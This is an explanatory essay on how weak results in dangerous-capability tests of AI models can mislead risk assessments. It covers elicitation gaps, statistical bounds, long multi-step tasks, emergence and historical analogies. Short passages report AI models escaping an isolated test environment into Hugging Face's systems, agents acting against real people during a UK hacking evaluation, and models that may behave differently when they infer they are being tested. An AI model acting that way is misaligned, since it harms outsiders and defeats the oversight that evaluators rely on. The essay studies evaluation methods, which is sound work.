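# Why weak early versions of a capability mislead risk assessments

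## What a weak test result is used for in risk assessment

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, as distinct from what it tends to do. Developers and governments run these tests before a new model's release, partly to look for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause severe harm if someone used them. Examples include writing software exploits (programs that break into a computer through a flaw in its code) and guiding work on a biological weapon. Often the model fails most attempts or manages only the easy tasks, and the people assessing the risk have to decide how much that should reassure them. They cannot determine from the score alone whether the system is harmless or has an early, weak form of an ability that will be dangerous within months.

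Evaluators score models in several ways. The simplest measure is the share of tasks a model completes. Another is its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A third is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the AI system than without it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from CSIS, a Washington research institute, recommends measuring how much closer a model brings a particular person or group to a particular harm. Of the three measures, uplift comes closest to this. A state laboratory and a lone amateur start with very different skills and resources, so the same model can help one a great deal and the other hardly at all.

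Companies decide in advance how they will respond to test results. OpenAI sorts its models by hacking ability into levels that include High and, above it, Critical. It rates a model Critical if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human intervention. GPT-6 Astra reached that level in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company responded by strengthening its protections against harmful cyber actions, isolating the model more strictly and monitoring its internal use. A weak result instead lets a developer release a model with lighter protection.

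Governments also test AI models, and the UK has a public body for this, the AI Security Institute (AISI). In the United States, the Trump administration settled the details of voluntary hacking tests in August 2026 (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not tell what score would count as reassuring.

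### The inability argument

A low score becomes a reason to release a model through an inability argument, the claim that a system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) present one for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Their template is for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a risk is acceptable, which nuclear and aviation engineers have long used.

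Goemans and colleagues' argument starts from a risk model, which names an attacker, a kind of harm and a target. In their example, a person without technical expertise wants to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The authors choose the least demanding attacks, reasoning that if an AI model cannot help with these, it is unlikely to help with harder ones. Evaluators then pick proxy tasks to stand in for the real attack, here "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which players solve security puzzles or get past a purpose-built defence. They run the AI model on these tasks, alone or with a person, and compare the results with a human baseline. If the novice with the model still does worse than a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker, the evaluators conclude that the model has failed the tasks and lacks the skill they stand for. They infer that it does not turn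 novices into apprentices, and therefore that this route to harm poses no unacceptable risk.

Treating a weak test result as evidence of low risk depends mostly on two assumptions. The tasks must resemble real attacks closely enough, and the test must have drawn out the model's best work. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets a stricter standard for the second assumption. The model should fail even after its developer has trained it on the proxy tasks, and it should keep failing as it learns or as people modify it during use.

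Developers can also argue that a system is safe without claiming that it is incapable of harm. In a control argument, they accept that the model has the ability and point to safeguards that stop it from doing harm. In a trustworthiness argument, they claim that the model could do the harm but reliably won't. Inability is the simplest of these arguments, and Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers largely relied on it. It has since become harder to defend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. Because of Astra, the inability argument also no longer holds for OpenAI's best model in hacking.

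Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, still uses inability arguments at the higher thresholds. Its label CB-1 is for a model that could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 is for one that could replace the rare experts needed to make a new weapon. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model fell short of CB-2, and in September it reached the same judgement about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". In July it had also concluded that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for the company's own research staff. These arguments bear on decisions about some of the strongest models in existence.

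### One model, two scores

The harmless benchmark ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a score can depend on the test. It is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover by playing. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics, scored 7.8% on it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the scaffolding, or harness, which is the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see a list of its past moves with brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time, and once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too.

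Without altering the model, OpenAI switched on two settings that its own products already used. One kept the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other summarised old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, compared with an estimated 48% for the average human tester.

Work of this kind is called elicitation, which means trying to get a model's best performance on a task through prompting, tools, training or more computation. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's test score and the score it can reach with better elicitation. Here the gap is at least 25 percentage points, because OpenAI raised the score by that much with scaffolding alone. It could also have tried post-training, which is training applied after a model's initial training on large amounts of data, for example by having the model practice on similar games.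 Evaluators also set a token budget, which limits how much text a model may read and write on a task and serves as a measure of the computation spent. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) Sol wrote about six times as much text with the forgetful harness as with the better one, so a tight budget would have lowered its score with the forgetful harness even further.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the successor model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, now reports both scores because the standard harness allows all models to be compared on equal terms, while the other shows what a model does with the features its maker built for it. The lower score is the fair one for ranking models, but the higher score matters more in a risk assessment because an attacker has no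 reason to leave useful settings off.

### Four ways a low score can mislead

The simplest way a weak result can mislead is by understating what the model can already do, as happened with Sol. Evaluators can check for this by rerunning the same model with better scaffolding or a larger token budget. If the score barely changes, the original result becomes more believable.

A test result can also become outdated, because people keep building tools for a model and training it after its release. If nobody had yet thought of summarising old moves, Sol's low score would have accurately reflected what anyone could do with it in July 2026, but not what they could do once someone had the idea. The relevant evidence is how much old models have gained from newer scaffolding and further training. Later gains matter most for models that anyone can download, because, as Goemans and colleagues point out,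 a developer cannot effectively take such a model offline once copies have spread.

A weak test result is also used to predict what the next model will be able to do. On the puzzle games, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness. Astra came out five weeks after OpenAI's post about Sol's poor showing. Hacking ability rose in a similar way. OpenAI had rated its models up to and including Sol as High, and in August 2026 it announced that it could no longer rule out Critical capabilities. Even a flawless test of Sol would not have prevented that surprise. The scores of successive models on one fixed test are direct evidence that a weak result can be a poor guide to the next model. The history of technology offers looser evidence, since many inventions went through an inferior phase, when they performed worse than what they later replaced.

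A model that usually fails can still succeed often enough to do harm. An Anthropic model that attacked the Firefox browser in early 2026 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred tries. But if each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance and three hundred give 95%. A more useful measure is therefore the number of successes over many attempts, considered together with the time and resources each attempt takes and whether the attacker can tell a success from a failure. An attacker can see whether an exploit worked and discard the ones that didn't, whereas each failure caused by faulty laboratory instructions may use up weeks and scarce materials.

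### Three questions that run together

Someone who reports that a model "is not dangerous" may be answering any of three questions. The first is whether the model is dangerous now, and understated scores and rare successes can affect that answer. The second is whether it will become dangerous in use, as people give it tools and train it further. The third is how soon a successor will be dangerous, which depends partly on the pace of progress between models.

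A test can answer questions about an existing model better than questions about its successor. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) separates judging existing models from forecasting future ones, because evaluators can interact with existing models but have to infer what future ones will be like. Even for an existing model, a success gives only a lower bound on ability, which the model may exceed, whereas an argument that the model is incapable of something needs an upper bound, a level it does not exceed under stated conditions. For the successor, developers look for precursor capabilities, which are easier abilities that they expect to appear before a dangerous one and serve as a warning. They may also keep a safety margin between measured performance and the level they treat as dangerous, to allow for error and improvement.

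Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 show why a judgment about the current model may not hold for a later one. Teams worked with the model on a research task about bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and graders marked their reports. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's test report, quotes the results. No team's report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but the graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but doubts that tests like these would catch a sudden jump in a later model before it happened.

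### Why evaluators rely on weak results anyway

Most of the dangers that developers test for have not occurred. Goemans and colleagues observed in 2024 that no language model release had led to a new kind of cyberattack. In biology, CSIS cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants in which AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly affect whether people completed a multistage task. CSIS also stresses that a model does not supply pathogens or enriched uranium. An evaluator who had treated every weak result as a hidden threat would have raised many false alarms. The record is worse in hacking, where OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models under test had broken out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

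Precaution also has drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which officials may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but may leave people exposed if they wait for proof. Restrictions can hinder defenders as well as attackers. After the July break-in, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours, work that CSIS says would otherwise have taken days. More demanding testing also carries risks. The UK institute gave AI agents internet access during a hacking evaluation, to match the tools a real attacker would have, and some of them acted against real people outside the test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing only after tightening security.

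If evaluators dismissed every low score because they might not have tried hard enough, low scores could not change any decision, and a developer might as well skip the test and treat all its models as dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart, who are among the sterner critics of capability evaluations, accept that a model's failure on a test could in principle be evidence against the risk of misuse. They say this requires evaluators to be better than any attacker at drawing out what the model can do, for instance because they can retrain it or use a version without safety training. It also requires that nobody steal the model, since theft would remove that advantage. They thought the evaluations of 2024 did not meet these conditions, but that evaluators could probably outdo amateurs who lack resources and expertise.

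## What can be inferred from a failed test

Passing a test sets a lower bound on a model's ability, but failing shows only that the model failed with the prompts, tools and training the evaluators gave it. Barnett and Thiergart base much of their criticism of capability evaluations on this difference. They argue that no number of failures sets an upper bound, because someone may later find a better way to use the same model. This has happened in hacking, where new scaffolding called Project Naptime raised an existing model's score many times over. Evaluators have no principled way to tell how much ability they have failed to draw out.

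Barnett and Thiergart also point to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a skill from material it reads while working. A model that looks harmless because it narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task could plausibly learn what it lacks while attempting it.

Lower bounds also need careful interpretation. If a model answers 60% of the questions in a standard hacking test, evaluators can expect it to answer about 60% of further questions of the same kind. Real targets aren't drawn from that pool of questions, so evaluators need a further inference to conclude that a model that succeeds in the test would succeed in an attack.

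### How far a failure should shift a belief

A failed test can be good evidence that a model lacks a capability, even if it is not proof. The strength of that evidence depends on the test's power, which is the chance that the test detects a capability the model has.

Suppose evaluators estimate a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability before they test it, and that models without the capability always fail the test. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 have the capability and 800 don't. A weak test misses the capability 70% of the time, so 140 of the 200 capable models fail, along with all 800 of the others. Failing this test lowers the chance that a model is capable only from 20% to about 15% (140 in 940). A strong test misses the capability only 5% of the time, so 10 capable models fail alongside the 800, and the chance drops to about 1.2%, a sixteenth of the original estimate.

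Whether 1.2% is low enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard rule from decision theory. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, the developer should release only when the odds of danger are 1 to 100 or lower. The strong test leaves odds of 10 to 800, or 1 to 80, which is slightly too high. To meet the threshold, the test could miss at most 4% of capable models.

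One objection is that nobody knows the miss rate, or how often the test fails to find a capability the model has. An evaluator who puts it at 5% assumes that the test nearly always draws out what the model can do, which Barnett and Thiergart doubt. Kaur proposes a positive control, in which evaluators run the same procedure on a reference model known to have the capability and count how often they find it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the detection rate.

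Evaluators also need to know how often the procedure flags an acceptable model. In one of Kaur's made-up examples, a testing campaign finds problems in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign finds none, the odds of danger fall ninefold, which would take the 20% estimate below 3%. If it instead found problems in 85% of acceptable models, finding none would lower the estimate only to about 14%.

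Evaluators most need positive controls when no model has yet shown the capability, but they then have no obvious reference model and must use an easier task or train a stand-in. The tested model may also differ from the reference model in a way that matters. Kaur notes that if the tested model behaves differently once it infers that it is in a test, the control will make the procedure look better at detecting the capability than it is.

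Repeating a test helps less when the failures share a cause. If a model fails the weak test three times for unrelated reasons, the chance that it is capable falls from 20% to about 8%. But if one fault causes all three failures, such as a harness that deletes the model's notes, the estimate falls to 15% after the first run and the next two don't change it. A different elicitation method would be more informative than another run.

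I think this leaves Barnett and Thiergart right about proof and too sweeping about evidence.

A failed test is not by itself strong evidence that a capability is missing when no one has measured how often the test misses capabilities that are present. If that miss rate has been measured on a suitable control and is low, a failure can justify a large change of mind.

### Zero successes in *n* tries

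A failed test often consists of *n* attempts at one task, all of which fail. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A 95% upper bound on the success rate is the largest *p* for which that chance is still at least 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). When *n* is large, this is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This approximation is called the rule of three.

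Ten failures give an exact bound of 26% (the shortcut gives 30%), and 300 failures give about 1%. Drug safety specialists use the same rule. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes it as the method regulators require when a suspected side effect never appeared in a drug's trials.

Even with a 1% bound, an attacker may succeed by trying many times. At a success rate of 1%, one who makes 1,000 attempts can expect ten successes and has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting none. The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. The table shows the worst case still possible after each clean record.

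| Failed attempts in the test, with no success | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | almost 100% |
| 300 | 1% | more than 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

To show by this method that an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has at most a 1% chance of succeeding, evaluators would need to run 300,000 attempts without a success. They can rarely run that many when each attempt takes a model hours.

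Some benchmark reports give pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats it as an optimistic bound on capability. For risk assessment, that bound applies only to someone who stops after *k* attempts, because further attempts could solve more tasks.

Kaur examines the same problem for sets of prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, such as the widely used AdvBench, which has 520 prompts. If a model's true rate of harmful replies is 1 in 100, a set of that size will almost certainly catch at least one. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, the model will give no harmful replies 59% of the time, and at 1 in 10,000, 95% of the time. A clean result is therefore good evidence against common failures but poor evidence against rare ones. Kaur also finds that a clean result barely changes the odds that some method could get a harmful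 reply from the model, however many prompts the set contains. Much of the disagreement arises because the statistics put a bound on how often a model succeeds under a particular method, whereas Barnett and Thiergart are asking what it could do under any method.

The rule also assumes that the attempts are alike. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) starts from the premise that each task has its own success probability, which an average over tasks conceals. If a model fails ten times on each of 30 tasks, the 300 failures put an upper bound of 1% on its average success rate, but the bound for any single task is still 26%. The single-task bound matters because an attacker needs only one task on which the model works.

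Similar prompts cause a related problem, because a model that fails one is likely to fail the others for the same reason. Kaur gives the usual correction. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, 300 prompts provide about as much information as 88 independent ones. The bound then rises from 1% to about 3.4%.

When a clinical study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise such studies, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The rule of three deals only with the number of patients. In an AI test, 10,000 failed attempts with poor scaffolding give a tight bound on the model's success rate with that scaffolding, but not with better scaffolding.

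### Bounding the attacker instead of the model

Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators assessing misuse need only consider what people can get out of a model, not everything it could ever do. This makes a conditional upper bound possible.

The developer first identifies the people it is worried about, then hires a test team with more skill, more labour and better tools. If the team can't use the model to do the dangerous task, those people presumably can't either. For instance, a hundred full-time contractors would probably outnumber all the lone terrorists likely to try, and most would be better at the work. Comparing two groups of people is easier than measuring the model's hidden ability directly.

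A failed test bounds a model's capability only as long as the deployment stays fixed, with the same model, tools and surroundings. When somebody publishes better scaffolding, attackers can use it, and the team can't rely on the old result until it has tested the new method too. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can run the test again and tighten access if the result changes. For a model that anyone can download, the team would have to test every improvement that any researcher or hobbyist might ever make, which no team can do.

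State attackers are also difficult because they keep their abilities secret, so the developer can't make the comparison with any confidence. Barnett and Thiergart add that a state with good hackers may have little use for a model weaker than they are, unless the model lets it automate attacks cheaply on a large scale.

The rule of three suggests that the team must also make enough attempts. Suppose each attempt by the contractors is ten times as likely to succeed as an attacker's. If they fail 300 times, the upper bound on their success rate is 1%, and the attacker's is 0.1%. An attacker who automates 1,000 attempts could still have a 63% chance of getting through. A more skilled team needs fewer attempts, but skill alone isn't enough. The task must also resemble the real harm, and comparing the contractors' skill with the attacker's can't show whether it does.

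Within those limits, this is the best available case for treating a failed test as an upper bound on what a model can do. But it covers only one model in one setting, and a successor by definition changes the setting. To predict what later models will be able to do, evaluators look at how scores change from one model to the next, and those scores can be misleading when the task is long.

### Why long tasks hide progress

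Breaking into a company's network can take dozens of steps. If a model completes each step with probability *r*, and the steps are independent, it completes all *L* steps with probability *r*^*L*. The table uses *L* = 32, the length of one simulated network attack that evaluators use to test models.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps | Chance that ten attempts all fail | Average steps completed before the first failure |
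|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 99% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 3.4% | 71% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 12% | 15.3 |
| 99% | 72% | almost 0% | 27.2 |

If a model's reliability on each step of a long attack rises from 80% to 90%, it makes half as many errors, but an evaluator who runs ten attempts will probably see no success at either level. At 95%, at least one of the ten attempts will probably succeed, and at 99%, most will. An evaluator who counted only completed attacks would record nothing for two model generations and then report a breakthrough, although the models had been improving throughout.

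Real steps are not independent, so the formula can err in either direction. A model may notice a failed step and repair it or work around it, and so do better than the formula predicts. It may also become less reliable as a job goes on, in which case success rates measured on the early steps will make the prediction too high.

When the steps of a task share a cause of success or failure, multiplying their success rates can greatly underestimate how often the whole task succeeds. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case in which one hidden factor decides every step at once. If that factor is favourable 10% of the time, each step of a two-step task succeeds 10% of the time, and so does the whole task. Multiplying the two rates would give 1%. In a 32-step task with 90% reliability per step, the same mechanism would produce a 90% success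 rate, whereas multiplying would give 3.4%.

Evaluators can learn more from a long task by testing each stage separately. They start the model at each stage, with the earlier ones already completed, and see whether it can continue. Phuong and colleagues did this in 2024 with two of Google's Gemini models. On one four-stage task, both models failed all ten unguided attempts at every stage. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used these results to ask how many more attempts could be allowed while keeping the chance of completing the task below 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

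What can be inferred from a failed test depends on whether the model keeps its progress after a failure. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, the record covers at least 169 attempts at single stages, or 185 by a more exact calculation. If it keeps the stages it has already passed, the same record covers only 10. Suppose the model's success rate is 8.8% per stage, the highest rate consistent with the record if all four stages are equally hard. In 100 attempts, it has less than a 1% chance of finishing if it loses its progress after each failure, and about a 98% chance if it keeps it. Many intrusions are closer to the second case, because a stolen password usually still works after a later step fails.

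These figures are based on the assumptions that a stage prepared by the evaluators is as hard as the same stage reached by the model itself, and that there is no other way to reach the goal. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues acknowledge that they test neither assumption. They also cite a finding by Højmark and colleagues that estimates built from stages can understate how often a model completes the whole task.

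### The dispute over emergent abilities

In the early 2020s, researchers argued at length about whether language models improve suddenly or only appear to. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. The paper collected dozens of examples. In one, versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, scored close to zero on simple arithmetic across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

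A language test called Word in Context is a useful example for risk assessment. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on it when given a single worked example. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training method might be the cause, and proposed training a different kind of model. Google then built PaLM, a much larger model without the proposed redesign, and it beat chance. GPT-3's failure was real, but it was not evidence that its design or training method made success impossible.

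*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that sudden jumps in language models' scores came mostly from how the tests were scored. The arithmetic is the same as for long tasks, with tokens in place of steps. If an answer counts only when every token is right, a steady fall in the error rate per token produces a score that stays near zero and then rises sharply.

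Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the GPT-3 family's answers by how many edits each would need to become correct, and the apparent jump in ability became a steady improvement. They then kept the all-or-nothing scoring but used more test questions, and found that even the small models were above chance. Some of the earlier zeros had come from tests too small to register a low success rate. They also reviewed the claimed emergent abilities that Wei had compiled in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of those cases appeared under two scoring rules that give no credit for a near miss.

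Stanford's AI institute, HAI, presented the finding as a reason to perhaps put the worry about unpredictable capabilities "to bed". That went further than the paper, which states that language models may still have emergent abilities and that its own independence assumption is false. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought the work had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

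Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation. They found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the correct text, improved even while its task scores stayed flat. But they could not predict from the loss at what size the ability would appear. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) challenged the scoring explanation more directly. It tracked models during training on two sets of exam questions and scored them with smooth measures, including one that Schaeffer and colleagues had used. Performance still rose sharply only after the loss had fallen below a certain point.

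Later research has not settled whether new abilities appear suddenly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in very small models, while *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes another explanation, that larger models are better at learning from examples in a prompt and at following instructions. If so, some apparently new abilities are improvements in using the examples and instructions in a test, and a poor score may partly reflect how the evaluators prompted the model.

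The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if scores jump on a pass-or-fail measure but rise smoothly on a finer one. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews the dispute and suggests that it depends on how a measure relates to mastering the task as well as on the measure's mathematical form. In risk assessment, that means asking how the measure relates to the harm.

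### When the harm is all or nothing

An attacker who completes 31 of the 32 steps needed to shut down a power station has not shut it down. Partial credit makes the score smoother, but it doesn't make the harm more gradual. How often the current model completes all the steps is still the relevant measure of whether it can do the damage.

Measures finer than pass or fail are more useful for anticipating new capabilities. In the 32-step table, the average number of steps completed rises from 4.0 to 8.7 while the evaluator would probably still see no finished attack. Someone who tracked that average would have noticed the improvement a generation earlier.

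Forecasting from a model's average reliability across the steps of a task is risky, because a single hard step can prevent the model from finishing. If a model completes each of 31 steps in a 32-step task 99% of the time but always fails the remaining one, its average reliability is 96% and its chance of finishing is zero. If its successor learns to do the missing step as reliably as the others, average reliability rises by only three percentage points, but the chance of finishing rises to 72%. That is a real change in what the model can do, whatever scoring rule evaluators use. They can prepare for it only if they record results for each step and know which one is blocking the model.

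### Precursors and late warnings

Developers have tried to get around this by testing for precursor capabilities, easier abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart note that the first version of Anthropic's safety policy and Google DeepMind's framework both relied on a buffer between the two. As long as tests did not find the easier ability, the company could assume it was safe to continue.

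Testing for a precursor works when the test detects it early enough for the company to add protections before the dangerous ability arrives. One of the two failures Barnett and Thiergart describe occurs when the gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability is shorter than the time between tests, so both can arrive before the next test. If the precursor comes two months before the dangerous ability and the company tests every six months, it has only about a one in three chance of catching the precursor in time.

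In the other case, there is no warning period, because the dangerous ability arrives without the expected precursor or at the same time as it. A single cause might produce both. Suppose the precursor is an eight-step task and the danger is the 32-step attack. If one new model raises reliability per step from 80% to 99%, success on the precursor rises from 17% to 92% and success on the full attack rises from almost nothing to 72%, all in the same release. More frequent testing would not have given a warning. Barnett and Thiergart present this as a possibility and give no example of a dangerous capability arriving this way.

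The Bayesian calculation also applies here. Suppose the company puts the chance that its next model will be dangerous at 20%. If it believes that 70% of dangerous models are preceded by a visible precursor, finding none lowers the estimate to about 7%. If it believes that only 30% are, the estimate falls to about 15%. How much a negative result should lower the estimate therefore depends on how reliably the precursor comes first, which the test itself cannot measure.

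Even a precursor that does come first may go unnoticed for a while. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model this delay mathematically. They place all dangers on a single scale and estimate how dangerous a system is by the highest level it demonstrates in testing. In their model, a system cannot pass a test above its true level, so the estimate is never too high and is often too low.

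If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, with sensitivity *k*, the chance of having noticed that a system has passed a threshold is 1 − e^(−*kd*), where *d* is how far past it the system is. That chance is zero at the threshold, 50% at a distance of about 0.7/*k*, and 95% at about 3/*k*. A developer that wants to be 95% sure of an alarm by the time a model becomes dangerous must set the alarm threshold about 3/*k* below the dangerous level. Doubling the sensitivity of the tests would halve that margin, but nobody has yet measured *k* for a real set of tests.

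## New technologies that began worse than what they replaced

A company that tests for precursor capabilities relies on a guess about how long a weak ability will stay weak. Capable AI models are too recent to test that guess on their own, so people look to older technologies, many of which were at first worse than what they later replaced. Some people who judged these technologies at that stage wrote down their reasoning. A musket has little in common with a language model, but its early judges had a similar problem, because they had only its poor early performance to go on.

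### Guns and longbows

Hand-held guns reached European armies in the fourteenth century as crude tubes, which a soldier fired by touching a hot wire or a coal to a hole. England kept relying on the longbow, whose last great victory was at Flodden in 1513. Chenevix Trench writes in *From Arquebus to Rifle* that the longbow remained the deadliest personal weapon until the middle of the nineteenth century, and that gunmakers tried for more than 300 years to equal its accuracy, range and speed. If he is right, armies spent centuries choosing the worse weapon. As evidence of the longbow's accuracy, he cites H. A. Ford, a nineteenth-century archer who put 69 out of 72 arrows into a 28-inch circle at 100 yards.

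The usual explanation for that odd choice is training. In the 1950s the historian Michael Roberts argued that the bow was better than the sixteenth-century gun, but that guns made training simpler and cheaper. Bow vs. Musket's *Musketeers Were Not Easier to Train than Archers*, a blog post that quotes its sources at length, rejects the training explanation. English officers debating the two weapons in print in the late sixteenth century compared their lethality, range, reliability and rate of shot, but nobody on either side listed quick or cheap training among the gun's advantages. A musketeer handled loose powder next to a burning cord, and a clumsy one could blow up the men beside him. In 1598 Robert Barret, who thought the bow obsolete, proposed giving guns to the trained men and leaving bows to the untrained.

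Gunners were also more expensive to train. Archers practised at their own expense, whereas a plan of 1567 to train 4,000 gunners would have cost £16,656 a year, or about 125 days' pay for each man at the ordinary wage of eight pence a day. The post's author, who shoots both weapons, concedes that a musket is far easier to aim and takes less strength. Roberts therefore had a point about learning to hit a target, but that skill did not by itself make someone a useful soldier.

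If training doesn't explain why muskets replaced bows, their effect in battle might. In ACOUP's *Why Archers Didn't Volley Fire*, the military historian Bret Devereaux writes that a good archer could shoot six or more arrows a minute, though only for a minute or two before he tired. A musketeer needed 20 to 30 seconds to reload, so the archer shot two or three times as fast. But arrows could not pierce good plate armour at practically any distance, while a musket ball could pierce most armour and would disable or kill almost anyone it hit.

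Whether the gun was inferior to the bow in 1580 depends on what one counts. It fired fewer shots per minute, and would for more than two centuries. Accuracy is disputed: Chenevix Trench favours the bow, while Bow vs. Musket reports more hits with a musket. The gun did more damage to a man in armour, and most English officers who wrote about the two weapons seem to have thought this mattered more. Ranking the weapons by rate of shot would have missed this, and an evaluator of AI models can make the same mistake. A model that does worse than a human expert on most measures may still be dangerous if it does better on the one that decides the outcome, which in hacking might be the cost of each attempt.

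The English state was slow to abandon the bow. From 1573 it trained some of its militia with guns and pikes and left the rest largely with bows. Charles I, nostalgic for archery, ordered in 1627 that a quarter of the men on one expedition carry bows, and he did not repeal the law that compelled archery practice until 1631. Guns took roughly two centuries from the first hand cannons to become the weapon a well-funded army would choose.

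### Steam on the Atlantic

The American steamship *Savannah* crossed from Georgia to Liverpool in 29 days in 1819, running its engine for only about 80 hours and sailing the rest of the way. A fast sailing ship could have made the crossing in less time. After failing to sell it as a steamer, the owners removed the engine and used it as a sailing ship.

Sceptics over the next two decades reasonably argued that a steamer, which had to carry its own coal, would have little room for anything else on a long route because the engines of the time burned so much. Dionysius Lardner, a popular lecturer on science, calculated in 1836 that a steamer could go a little over 2,000 miles before it needed more coal. New York is about 3,000 miles from Britain. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel countered that the coal a hull can hold grows with the cube of its length, while the power needed to push it through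 the water grows roughly with the square, so a large enough ship could cross any ocean. His *Great Western* reached New York in April 1838 after 15 days at sea, with about 200 tons of coal left.

Sail lasted much longer than the two years that Lardner's limit had. Steamships won the mail and the passengers who would pay for speed in the 1840s, but sailing ships went on carrying bulk cargo to Asia and Australia, where coal was expensive. Two changes let steamships undercut them. Compound engines, which use the same steam twice, cut coal consumption heavily in the 1860s, and in 1869 the Suez Canal gave steamers a short cut that sailing ships could hardly use. Even so, Britain's steam tonnage passed its sailing tonnage only in the early 1880s. Steam overtook sail at different times depending on the cargo and the distance.

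Brunel then pushed his reasoning further with the *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), it never filled its holds and lost money for years, and on many measures nobody built a larger ship for four decades. Brunel was right that a bigger hull solves the coal problem, but that did not mean enough passengers would want to sail to the Far East.

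### The Atlantic telegraph

The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, finished in 1858, took 16 hours to carry one 98-word message. A ship took over a week, so the cable was much faster for short messages, but Grace calculates that a ship would have been quicker for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The engineers disagreed about how signals behave in very long cables, and the company's electrician tried to force signals through with high voltages that damaged the insulation. The cable stopped working within about a month.

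Undersea cables had a poor reputation by 1861. Companies had laid roughly 11,000 miles of them around the world, but only about 3,000 miles worked. A committee of the British government and the cable company spent two years investigating why each cable had failed. It concluded that engineers could have found and avoided most of the causes beforehand. This gave people a good reason to expect the next cables to do better, which they could not have inferred from the failure rate alone.

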